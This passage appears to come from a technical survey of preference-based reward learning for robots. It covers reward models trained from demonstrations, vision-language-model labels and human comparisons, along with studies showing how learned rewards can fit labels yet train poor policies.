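In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) try to avoid new labels altogether. Their reward model, Robometer, takes a video and a written instruction and estimates progress on the task from 0 to 1. They built it by further training a *vision-language model*, a network that has learned from images and text together, on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot.

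For a successful demonstration, the training target rises evenly, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. A failed attempt has no such obvious target, because the robot may make progress and then lose it. Liang and colleagues therefore also train the model to pick the better of two videos, with labels that a program can assign:

- A successful attempt beats a failed attempt at the same task.
- A video of the task in the instruction beats a video of a different task.
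- A stretch of a successful video beats the same stretch with part of it played backwards.

Robometer was tested on 976 new trajectories, some from robots that were not in the training data. A version of Kendall's tau measured how well its final rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The score was 0.31 when the model had learned only from progress, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order. The best earlier model, RoboReward, reached 0.50. All three versions of Robometer tracked progress almost equally well in successful videos, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, so a test on successes alone would not have shown the benefit of the comparisons.

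On a real robot arm, 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. The practice used no preference labels, but a person had to reset the scene between attempts. Specialising the model took much more data. Liang and colleagues raised its Kendall's tau from 0.44 to 0.80 by fine-tuning it on a robot-failure collection of 11,000 trajectories.

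Robometer thus shifts the work to recording and collecting data, which many laboratories share. It also learns less about an individual's preferences from those data than it would from preference labels, because every successful demonstration ends with a target of 1, whether the robot moved gently or roughly. Liang and colleagues add that the model can't sense contact forces, may miss rare kinds of failure, and has not been trained to recognise unsafe states.

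### One demonstration and ten queries

A person can convey more about the task by showing the robot what to do. In DemPref, the method that Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, propose, a demonstration narrows down the reward before the first query. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·Φ, and the weight vector w has a length of at most 1. After one demonstration with features Φ, the plausibility of w is proportional to

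$$e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi},$$

where β reflects how skilled the demonstrator is. Suppose a driver's demonstration scores 3 for speed and 1 for distance from other cars, and β is 1. A weight vector of (1, 0), which rewards only speed, gets e³ = 20.1, and (0, 1), which rewards only distance, gets e = 2.7. The first is now 7.4 times as plausible as the second. The algorithm then chooses queries by volume removal, as Bıyık and Sadigh did, but starts from these unequal plausibilities.

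Palan and colleagues compared the learned weights with the true ones on three simulated tasks. The table shows how many queries the algorithm needed to do as well without a demonstration as it did with one demonstration and ten queries.

| Task | Queries with one demonstration | Queries without |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

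One demonstration was therefore as useful as 10 to 25 queries. Three demonstrations helped more than one on Lunar Lander and early in the driving task. On the reaching task, three gave worse results than one, but better results than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the poorer quality of the demonstrations on that task, which led the algorithm to assign too much probability to the wrong weights. In the driving example, three identical demonstrations would raise the ratio from 7.4 to about 400. If all three were misleading in the same way, many answers would be needed to correct the estimate.

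The formula adds to this risk because it omits a normalising term that also depends on w. A high feature value then counts as evidence that the person wants that feature, even if every possible trajectory would have had a high value.

One remedy is to add the demonstration to the first query as a third option and ask for a ranking of all three trajectories. The top-ranked trajectory then becomes the third option in the next query, and so on. When the demonstration was poor, ten such rankings did as well as about 20 ordinary queries on Lunar Lander and far more than 25 on the driving task. Part of that gain comes from the extra information in a ranking.

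The demonstrations in these simulations came from an optimiser that knew the true reward. People found demonstrating harder. In a study with a real arm, 15 participants trained it once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration and 15 queries. They preferred the system with queries (p = 0.02) but didn't rate it as easier to use, partly because each query took about 45 seconds to compute. The study didn't test queries alone, so it doesn't show how much labelling the demonstration saved.

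### Correcting a prior reward

DemPref's reward function has only a handful of weights. A neural reward model could also be trained on demonstrations first and then fine-tuned on preference labels, but when Cao and colleagues tried this on Button Press, the success rate stalled at 20%. They suggest that the demonstrations cover only part of what the agent later does, so the pretrained reward is unreliable on the rest. They also suggest that switching loss functions destabilises training and makes the network lose what it had learned.

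Their *residual reward model* leaves the first reward untouched and learns a correction to it:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'(s,a,r^0(s,a)).$$

Here $r^0$ is the prior reward and $r'$ is a network that the algorithm fits to the preference labels, with outputs between −1 and 1. This model reached 100% with the same reward from demonstrations as its prior. The comparison doesn't show which explanation matters more. However, a change of loss function can't be the only explanation, because the reward models of Marta and colleagues forgot their original task even though both stages of training used preferences.

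Cao and colleagues tested three kinds of prior: one written by hand, one written as a program by the language model GPT-5, and one derived from 50 demonstrations. With batches of five labels, the first two kept success rates of at least 85%, while PEBBLE stayed below 60%. The prior from demonstrations did worse with batches this small.

A good prior also protects against wrong labels. When 10% of the labels on Button Press were wrong, Meta-Reward-Net alone had a success rate of 16%. Adding the prior from demonstrations raised it to 47%, GPT-5's prior to 91% and the hand-written prior to 99%. With 15% wrong labels, all three priors still helped, but the success rates stayed below 50%.

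The hand-written prior already encodes much of the true reward. It penalises the distance from the hand to the object and from the object to the goal, and the true reward for Button Press depends mainly on the same two distances. Some of the saving in labels therefore comes from the programmer's knowledge of the task. The prior wasn't sufficient without labels, since policies trained on the priors alone succeeded at most 60% of the time.

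The reward that GPT-5 provides as a prior can be plausible but systematically wrong. For the walking robot, it correctly uses speed, posture and height, but it adds them, while the true reward multiplies posture by a term for speed. A robot that stands still at full height gets half of the maximum under GPT-5's reward and a sixth under the true one. The preference labels have to correct this error.

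The labels can correct even larger errors. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written prior, the method still reached 100%. If the right reward is x and the prior gives −x, the correction has to supply 2x. The correction is limited to between −1 and 1, so it can fully do this only if x is between −0.5 and 0.5. A prior with larger errors could outweigh the labels, which is why Cao and colleagues scale down priors whose values vary too widely.

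The method also learned faster than PEBBLE on a window-opening task with 400 labels from five volunteers. However, the interface showed each segment's total reward above the clip as a guide, so these labels may resemble scripted ones more than unaided human judgements would.

### Asking a vision-language model for the labels

Another option is to keep the usual training loop but replace the teacher with a vision-language model. RL-VLM-F (Wang et al., 2024) gives the model two images of the robot's workspace and a description of the task, such as "open the drawer". The model analyses the images in a first call, and in a second it labels which one shows the better outcome or marks the pair as undecided. The algorithm then fits the reward model to these labels.

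RL-VLM-F needs no human labels, but querying the vision-language model takes time. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) puts the time per query at about five seconds. At that rate, the 20,000 queries in the standard RL-VLM-F set-up take about 28 hours. The method needs so many queries partly because each one compares single images.

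ROVED gets most of its labels from a much smaller model. This model turns the task description and each image into vectors, and the cosine between them serves as the image's reward. ROVED labels the segment with the higher total reward as preferred. Each label takes less than 0.009 seconds, but a reward from this model alone was too noisy for the robot to learn the tasks.

ROVED decides which of the vision-language model's labels to trust by comparing them with its reward model's predictions. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability of P, the divergence between label and prediction is −ln P. The upper threshold on this divergence is 6.9. The lower threshold changes during training, and the table assumes it is 3.

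| Probability of the labelled winner | Divergence | What ROVED does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7 | Keeps the cheap label |
| 0.02 | 3.9 | May ask the teacher |
| 0.0005 | 7.6 | Reverses the cheap label |

The teacher therefore labels pairs on which the reward model and the vision-language model disagree, rather than pairs on which the reward model is merely undecided. The teacher gives 250 labels at the start and then labels at most 32 of every 128 new pairs. ROVED also uses the teacher's labels to train two small layers on top of the vision-language model, to improve that model's later labels. Without this training, the success rate rose at first and then fell.

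On most of the eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many teacher labels. The saving was 64% on Button Press, 67% on Sweep Into and 80% on opening a drawer. It rose to 75–90% when the smaller vision-language model had already adapted to a related task, such as opening a door before opening a drawer; in the best case, ROVED needed 2,500 labels instead of 25,000. With the large vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher, ROVED needed 10,000 queries where RL-VLM-F used 20,000.

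These percentages are large, but the remaining budgets are still in the thousands. Ghosh and colleagues report how well the policies performed but not how often the cheap labels were correct, so it is hard to predict the saving on a task where the cheap model is less accurate.

### Ranking several images at once

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, reduce the number of calls to the large model instead. They have GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images in one call. A ranking of five implies ten pairwise preferences. The reward model learns from the whole ranking under the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item:

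$$P(\sigma^{(1)}\succ\dots\succ\sigma^{(K)})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\hat G(\sigma^{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat G(\sigma^{(j)})}}.$$

For three images with predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking the best one first is 0.67, and the probability of then picking the second best is 0.73. The probability of the full ranking is therefore 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. With two images, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

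The best version with rankings reached a mean success rate of 86% and matched training on the true reward for opening a drawer. Rankings, either under the Plackett–Luce model or split into pairs, gave the highest success rate among the preference-based methods in two of the three environments, but no ranking size was best in all three. Choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results gives rankings an advantage over pairs, which have only one size. Someone training a robot on a new task would have to choose the size in advance.

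Katkuri and colleagues also ran a preliminary test that used one ranking call per round of training, compared with four calls for ordinary pairs and eight for RL-VLM-F. This reduces the calls needed for AI labels but doesn't reduce human work, because none of these methods used human labels.

### Avoiding questions the model can't answer

A vision-language model often gives no preference when two clips look alike, which wastes the call. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on the model's past responses to predict the probability that it will answer, then multiplies this probability by the pair's information gain. A pair with a gain of 0.30 bits and a 90% chance of an answer scores 0.27, higher than the 0.10 for a pair with a gain of 0.48 bits and a 20% chance. Wu and colleagues found that the model answered more often and more accurately when the clips were visually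 distinct.

SPEAR reports two systematic errors with RL-VLM-F's prompt. The model tended to favour the clip it saw second, and it sometimes attributed details of one clip to the other. SPEAR therefore has the model describe each clip separately before comparing them, and encourages it to decline to choose when the evidence is weak.

SPEAR also uses the model to write a rough initial reward in code, based on cues such as the distance between the gripper and the object. This reward gets the robot moving towards the object, so that its trajectories are worth comparing. Once returns under this reward stop improving, SPEAR switches to the reward learned from preferences.

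SPEAR's success rate averaged 88% over six robot-arm tasks, compared with 65% for RL-VLM-F. Most of the gain came from opening a drawer, where success rose from 11% to 87%, and pressing a button from above, where it rose from 13% to 58%. A reward written by a language model and used without preferences reached only 17% and 22% on these two tasks, so combining it with preferences worked much better than using either alone. On three of the other tasks, RL-VLM-F was within two percentage points of SPEAR.

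### When the model's preferences differ from the person's

Random mistakes by an AI teacher average out over many labels. If the order of the clips is random, even a tendency to favour the second clip acts like random error. A consistent preference for a kind of behaviour other than the intended one does not average out, and training on more labels only fits the reward model more closely to the wrong preference.

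The success rates for ROVED, SPEAR and listwise ranking don't tell us much about this problem, because they measure whether the robot completed the task in the instruction. A model's labels will usually match a person's on whether a drawer is open. They are more likely to differ on how the robot should do the task. In one real-robot test, for example, Marta and colleagues wanted an arm to close a drawer slowly. A single image of a closed drawer doesn't show how fast it closed, so RL-VLM-F could not learn this preference from any number of image pairs. SPEAR's clips do show speed, but its queries are about progress on the task. If both clips end with a closed drawer, the model may well give no preference, and SPEAR then learns to avoid such pairs, although a person could easily choose between them.

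ROVED asks a person to label a pair of segments only if its vision-language model and its reward model disagree. Suppose the vision-language model scores an image 0.3 if the drawer is closed and 0.2 if it is open. In a segment of 50 steps, an arm that closes the drawer after 10 steps scores 10 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.3 = 14, and one that takes 40 steps scores 11. The vision-language model's label therefore favours the fast arm. After enough such labels, the reward model might give the fast arm a 90% chance of being preferred. The divergence between that prediction and the label is then only 0.1, so ROVED keeps the label and never shows the pair to a person, even one who would prefer the slow arm.

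## Direct tests of the learned reward

Most of the results so far come from measuring the performance of the policy trained alongside the reward model. That policy can do well even when the reward model is faulty, and accurate predictions of the teacher's labels don't guarantee a good policy either. Several studies therefore test the reward model more directly by checking its predictions on new labels, training new policies on it, or replacing it with a constant to see whether the learned reward mattered at all.

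### Accurate predictions, poor policies

Tien and colleagues trained their reward models on far more labels than most methods use. To produce trajectories of very different quality, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. A scripted teacher compared every trajectory with every other. They then fitted a reward model to the labels and trained a policy on it for a million steps.

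In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Labels | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success rate | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | |
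| | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | |
| | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | |
| | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | |

These failures came from errors in the learned reward, not from a failure to maximise it. On Reacher with 52,326 labels, the policy trained on the reward model scored 45.0 under that model, while a policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. Under the true reward, the two policies scored −42.7 and −5.6 respectively.

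The accuracy figures are high partly because the test is easy. The trajectories had six levels of randomness, so if the levels were equally common, about 84% of pairs compared trajectories from different levels. A learned reward that only roughly captures the task can still tell a skilled trajectory from a clumsy one.

The 52,326 labels in the largest set also contain less information than their number suggests, because they all follow from a single ranking of 324 trajectories. An error-free teacher could produce that ranking with about 2,400 comparisons, which is still a lot for a task as simple as Reacher.

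The results differed on HalfCheetah, a running task. With 7,140 labels, the reward model scored the policy trained on the true reward about as highly as the policy trained on the reward model itself, and with 52,326 labels it scored the true-reward policy much higher. The success rate with the most labels was still only 33%, but here the optimisation is probably the cause. Tien and colleagues think the reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on one feature, forward speed.

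### How the reward models went wrong

In Feeding, the reward model learned signed distance to the mouth instead of absolute distance. Let d be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The robot should make |d| small. But in nearly all the recordings the spoon approaches from the front, where d and |d| are equal, so a reward of −d fits the labels about as well as −|d|. The two rewards differ only behind the mouth. At 10 cm behind it, −|d| is −10, while −d is +10, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. So the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

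In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. Speed and reward were slightly correlated in the recordings, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose that weight is 0.1. If speeds in the recordings vary by about 1, the speed term changes the reward by only about 0.1 and affects few labels, but a policy that spins the arm at a speed of 50 gains 5 on every step.

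Tien and colleagues use the term *causal confusion* for cases like this, where the reward model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good. They then varied several factors that might cause the confusion.

**Distractor features.** The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. Removing the other inputs (distractors), such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

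**Wrong labels.** When the teacher mislabeled some pairs, the reward model often stayed accurate on new pairs while the policy got much worse. In one comparison, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy trained a worse policy than one with 98.5%. When about 3% of the labels were wrong, adding more labels could do harm.

EPIC distances measured on Feeding show why accuracy did not reveal the problem. The reward model fitted to noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one fitted to error-free labels on the training trajectories (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states and actions that the policies later visited (0.164 against 0.130).

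**Hidden state.** In Feeding, the robot succeeded 4% of the time when the reward model couldn't observe the food, compared with 97% when it could. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so results on this task must vary a lot with the set-up or the random seed. The EPIC distance was already 0.68 on the training trajectories, so this error, unlike the previous one, was visible there.

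**Rewards that combine several inputs.** Scratching requires touching the right spot, moving along it and not pressing too hard. The reward model received all the necessary measurements but did not learn to combine them, even with more labels or a larger network. Adding one input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened greatly improved the policy.

### Low error without low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) gives a general explanation for these failures. It proves that if a reward model's average error on its data is low enough, the resulting policy is guaranteed to have low *regret*, the true return it loses compared with the best policy. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which the regret can still be high.

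The two halves are consistent because a small average error still allows large errors on rare steps. Suppose the average error is 0.01 and a particular step makes up one in 10,000 steps in the data. The learned reward for that step can then be wrong by as much as 100. To guarantee an error below 0.5 on that step, the average would have to be below 0.00005. If the error makes the reward too high, a policy trained to maximize the learned reward will repeat the step whenever it can, and the step will then make up most of the policy's behaviour.

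More labels from the same distribution reduce the average error, but they help with the rare step only when the labelled trajectories include it. If a misleading correlation holds in every training pair, more labels may not help at all. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was red in every training pair, and they then swapped the colours.

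A standard reward model was trained on picking together with a placing task in which the larger cube was blue. It predicted 57% of the pairs with swapped colours correctly with 200 labels per task and 69% with 2,000, compared with 50% for guessing. A standard model working from camera images was right on 87% of pairs with the familiar colours and 17% with the swapped ones, which is far enough below chance to show that its predictions depended mostly on colour.

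In Feeding, by contrast, more labels raised the success rate from 6% to 60%. The extra labels came with extra trajectories, some of which may have shown the spoon in places that the first 40 missed.

Accuracy on familiar pairs is also a poor measure of a reward model outside robotics. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a reward model for image captions can predict preferences more accurately without getting better at picking the best of several captions. Retraining the reward model on captions from the model it had to judge improved its picks, but its benchmark accuracy fell.

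### New policies on a frozen reward

Tien and colleagues collected their labels before training the policy. The usual training loop keeps collecting labels on the current policy's behavior, which should catch a robot that spins its arm. McKinney and colleagues applied the relearning test to reward models from such a loop. They froze each model and trained new policies on it from scratch.

The experiment used HalfCheetah and 2,000 labels from a scripted Bradley–Terry teacher, collected in 50 rounds. The number of labels stayed fixed, while the policy's training time between rounds varied from about 20,000 steps to about 160,000. Each setting had ten reward models, and each reward model was used to train five new policies.

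More training between rounds gave the original policy a higher true return, but new policies trained with the resulting reward models did worse. Choosing the setting by the original policy's normalised return would therefore have selected the reward models that were worst at training a new agent.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the data are imbalanced. With long gaps between rounds, the policy already runs well after the first few, so most of the labelled segments show good running and few show the stages between stumbling and running. A new policy starts out stumbling, where the reward model has had little to learn from. The labelled segments in two example runs fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it, for example by adding labels on poor behaviour.

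The effect may be weaker in PEBBLE, whose reward model averages three networks and whose exploration phase supplies varied early segments. The HalfCheetah experiment used a single network and no exploration phase. The effect did not appear on a 10×10 grid, where the reward model's EPIC distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 training steps but new policies did no worse.

McKinney and colleagues used a larger grid to test whether averaging several networks helps. The grid has an inner and an outer room joined by a narrow doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Because the original policy rarely left that room, the labels contained little information about the outer one, and a single network sometimes gave a few cells there very high rewards by accident. Some new policies trained on a single network did much better than the original policy, but almost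 as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Every new policy trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the original.

Averaging works here because the networks make different errors. If five networks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.9, so a cell elsewhere is less likely to be assigned a higher reward than the inner room. Averaging would not remove an error that all five share, such as the signed distance in Feeding. The original policy performed about the same with one network or five, so its return did not reveal the difference in the learned reward.

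In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), policies trained on a frozen reward model matched those trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks, including Reacher and HalfCheetah. But the model apparently learned from observed rewards, which are far more informative than preference labels, and on the continuous-control tasks it did so during random exploration.

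### Good policies from a constant reward

Offline learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings, has the opposite problem, because a policy can do well with a useless reward. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in standard datasets from the D4RL collection with zero or the dataset's average reward. The table shows the returns of policies trained with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a common offline algorithm.

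| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Maze2D-umaze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Maze2D-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On Hopper-medium, training with a constant reward worked slightly better than training with the true reward, so a preference-based method that does well on such a dataset may have learned nothing about the reward. On the two mazes, where the recordings show a ball rolling to many different places, training with a constant reward worked about as badly as acting at random.

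For AWR, the reason is partly visible in its formula. It chooses the policy π that maximises the average over the recordings of

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R-V(s)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where R is the return that followed action a in the recording, V(s) is the usual return from state s, and β is a setting. Actions that led to better-than-usual returns get more weight. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and the algorithm simply imitates the recordings, which is enough if they show good behaviour.

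Policies trained on wrong rewards sometimes do better than the recorded behavior, so imitation doesn't fully explain their performance. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. On several datasets, the agents did well with zero rewards, random rewards, and even the true reward with its sign reversed.

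They attribute this to a combination of the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low value to anything the recordings don't cover. This gives the agent what Li and colleagues call a *survival instinct*, a tendency to stay within the recorded behaviour in the long run. Many datasets also have a *positive bias*, in that staying within the recorded behaviour happens to be good for the task. For example, recordings of the hopping robot end when it falls, so the long ones show the robot staying upright.

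Suppose every recorded step has a reward of zero and the algorithm values whatever comes after the end of a recording at −100. At γ = 0.99, falling after 100 steps has a value of −100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = −37, while staying up for 1,000 steps has a value of almost zero. The agent therefore learns not to fall, even though the reward is zero at every step.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it is given, subject to staying within the data. If every policy that meets this description is nearly optimal under the true reward, the reward used in training hardly matters. It matters more when the data are varied. On recordings from many different policies for Hopper and Walker2D, another walking task, training with wrong rewards generally gave worse results than training with the true one. HalfCheetah recordings all have the same length, so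 surviving longer brings no advantage, and training with wrong rewards mostly gave no better results than imitation.

Varied recordings help a preference-based method distinguish between two candidate rewards, but they also leave the policy more ways to go wrong if the method picks the bad one. Narrow recordings limit these errors and make faults in the reward model harder to detect.

The effect of a constant reward also depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Shin and colleagues on recordings from HalfCheetah's earlier training, replacing the true reward with its average lowered AWR's return only from 4,138 to 3,935, but it lowered the return of conservative Q-learning (CQL), another offline algorithm, from 5,603 to 1,145. A constant-reward check therefore has to use the same algorithm as the method under test.

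Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) introduced LiRE in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and built new datasets on which random or constant rewards don't work. Existing methods failed on many of these tasks even with large numbers of preference labels. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses datasets of this kind.

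### Choosing queries where the reward matters

Shin and colleagues kept five datasets on which a constant reward did clearly worse than the true one, and used them to compare choosing queries by ensemble disagreement with choosing them at random. An error-free program provided the preference labels. On Maze2D-umaze, the learner started with 5 labels and got one more in each of five rounds.

In the table, 100 is the return with the true reward and 0 is the return of a random policy. Each figure is either the mean or the interquartile mean of three runs. The interquartile mean gives less weight to the best and worst runs.

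| Dataset | Random, mean | Disagreement, mean | Random, interquartile | Disagreement, interquartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| Maze2D-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 99.3 | 101.6 |
| Kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 75.2 | 138.5 |
| Flow Merge | 110.1 | 89.0 | not given | not given |

Shin and colleagues write that queries chosen by disagreement beat random queries on all five tasks, but by their own figures they did worse on Flow Merge, a traffic simulation. On Maze2D-medium, their lead of 15 points falls to less than one when the interquartile mean is used. If both averages come from the same three runs, one of the runs with random queries must have done no better than a random policy. Choosing queries by disagreement may therefore have helped mainly by avoiding an occasional very poor run, though three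 runs are too few to tell.

The ranking also depends on the offline algorithm. With CQL in place of AWR, random queries beat disagreement on both mazes, by 87 to 55 and by 41 to 33. On Flow Merge, disagreement gave the more accurate reward model (88% of new pairs correct, against 84%) but the worse policy.

The best evidence that the method learned from the labels comes from tasks that the recordings don't show, because imitation can't account for success on them. The method learned to move a ball anticlockwise around a maze, using recordings of the ball moving between random points and preferences from one of the researchers. In 200-step recordings of random actions on a cart with a pole, the pole was upright and in view for 23 steps on average. After training on preferences for balancing, the average rose to 111.

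In a pilot study, six people each answered 100 randomly chosen queries about Maze2D-medium. With 15 of one person's labels, the average return was 119.8 when the labelled queries were chosen at random and 117.3 when they were chosen by disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and about 30 for a constant reward. When the 15 were chosen from all 600 pooled answers, the returns were 122.5 for random choice and 122.6 for disagreement. The labels clearly improved the return, but the way they were chosen made little difference. Shin and colleagues think 100 queries are too few to choose from. All six participants also successfully taught the circling behaviour.

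### Getting labels that break the correlation

If a reward model rewards the wrong feature because two features always occur together in its data, it needs data in which one occurs without the other. Trajectories from the current policy could provide this, since training moves the policy towards behaviour the reward model overrates. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds, each time adding ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelling every new pair, and training the reward model and the policy a little further. The policy still performed poorly. PEBBLE and its successors learn many tasks using labels on the current policy's trajectories, but they don't start from a reward model already fitted to misleading data, which may explain part of the difference.

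Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data, using another network to estimate the distance. This made things worse, because the policy could now exploit that network's mistakes too. Fluri and colleagues show theoretically that restraining the policy in similar ways doesn't remove the problem either.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six grid tasks designed so that a wrong reward can fit the preference labels. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water is calm only at the goal, so a reward for calm water fits the labels, but an agent trained on that reward could stop anywhere.

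Their remedy, IMPEC, places each new trajectory in a single ranked list, much as LiRE does, and derives a label for every pair in the list. It adds the trajectory whose position in the list should give the most information about the reward. On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning and 13.3 for choosing single pairs by information gain, all with the same number of comparisons.

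On the simplest task, choosing pairs by information gain scored 7.3, compared with 12.9 for the standard method and 18.1 for IMPEC. Information gain doesn't help if all the candidate rewards favour calm water. IMPEC scored higher mostly because it fell into the trap in fewer of its five runs, and Chen and colleagues call their statistical evidence "not particularly strong". One wrong answer can misplace a trajectory relative to many others, and they tested only low levels of noise.

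Hwang and colleagues ask the teacher for a reason instead, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the algorithm splits the representation φ of each trajectory into a part along ψ and a remainder:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel.$$

The part along ψ has to account for the preference, and the remainder should add the same reward to both trajectories. If size lies along ψ and colour doesn't, colour can no longer explain the label.

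When the colours were swapped, this method predicted 82% of pairs correctly from 1,000 labels per task and 91% from 2,000, compared with 60% and 69% for the standard model. When only a quarter of the 1,000 labels came with reasons, it predicted 78% correctly. A looser version, which lets the remainder differ between the two trajectories, predicted 63% correctly from 1,000 labels.

The reasons in this test were ideal because a program supplied the same correct one every time. A person might give a vague or wrong reason, and giving any reason takes longer than just picking the preferred trajectory. But 200 labels with reasons gave 73% accuracy, which was higher than the accuracy from 2,000 labels without reasons, so a person could spend much longer on each label and still save time overall.

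## Studies with human labellers

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a program gave the preference labels in place of a person. Studies with human labellers are few and small, and the labeller is often one of the researchers. But these studies can measure how long people take to answer and how they choose, which experiments with a simulated labeller cannot.

### Contractors, backflips and one-legged walking

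For their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and had them compare clips lasting a second or two. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers used about 700 human labels for each simulated robot and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted labels to equally efficient. On Atari, they often did about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the shortfall came from labelling mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling that concentrated labels at certain stages of training. These ratios are rough, since each robot task had only one run with human labels, and the researchers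 labelled two of the tasks themselves.

In two cases people did better than the program. The contractors who judged a four-legged robot had instructions to prefer it standing upright, which guided learning better than the bonus for standing in the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, while the game's score rewards only the overtaking. But on Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

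People can also teach behaviour for which no reward function exists. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 labels, in less than an hour. In 2021, the PEBBLE team taught a similar robot to backflip with 50 labels and a four-legged one to wave a leg with 200. They also found that a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward could score well while walking on one leg, and they used human labels to get it to walk on both. Because the backflips had no true return to compare, the evidence for the large drop from 900 labels to 50 is that the videos look right.

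### One person and a drone

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a 220-gram drone to fly continuous vertical loops and tested it on real hardware. One person compared pairs of 1.25-second clips from a simulator, labelling 1,000 of 1,064 pairs and answering "I can't tell" for the other 64. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, or about 16 seconds per pair.

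The labeller had also designed the hand-written reward for the task, and so certainly understood the task. Excluding ties, the labels agreed with that reward only 60.7% of the time. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward misses what an observer values in a manoeuvre, such as smoothness and timing. Other causes may contribute to the disagreement. The reward penalises jittery control commands, and Merk and colleagues note that people can't see quantities like these in a video. The algorithm also picked some of the pairs because its reward networks disagreed about them, and such pairs are often hard to judge. Merk and colleagues report no repeated labels, so it is hard to tell whether the labeller's preferences really differed from the reward or the labelling was inconsistent.

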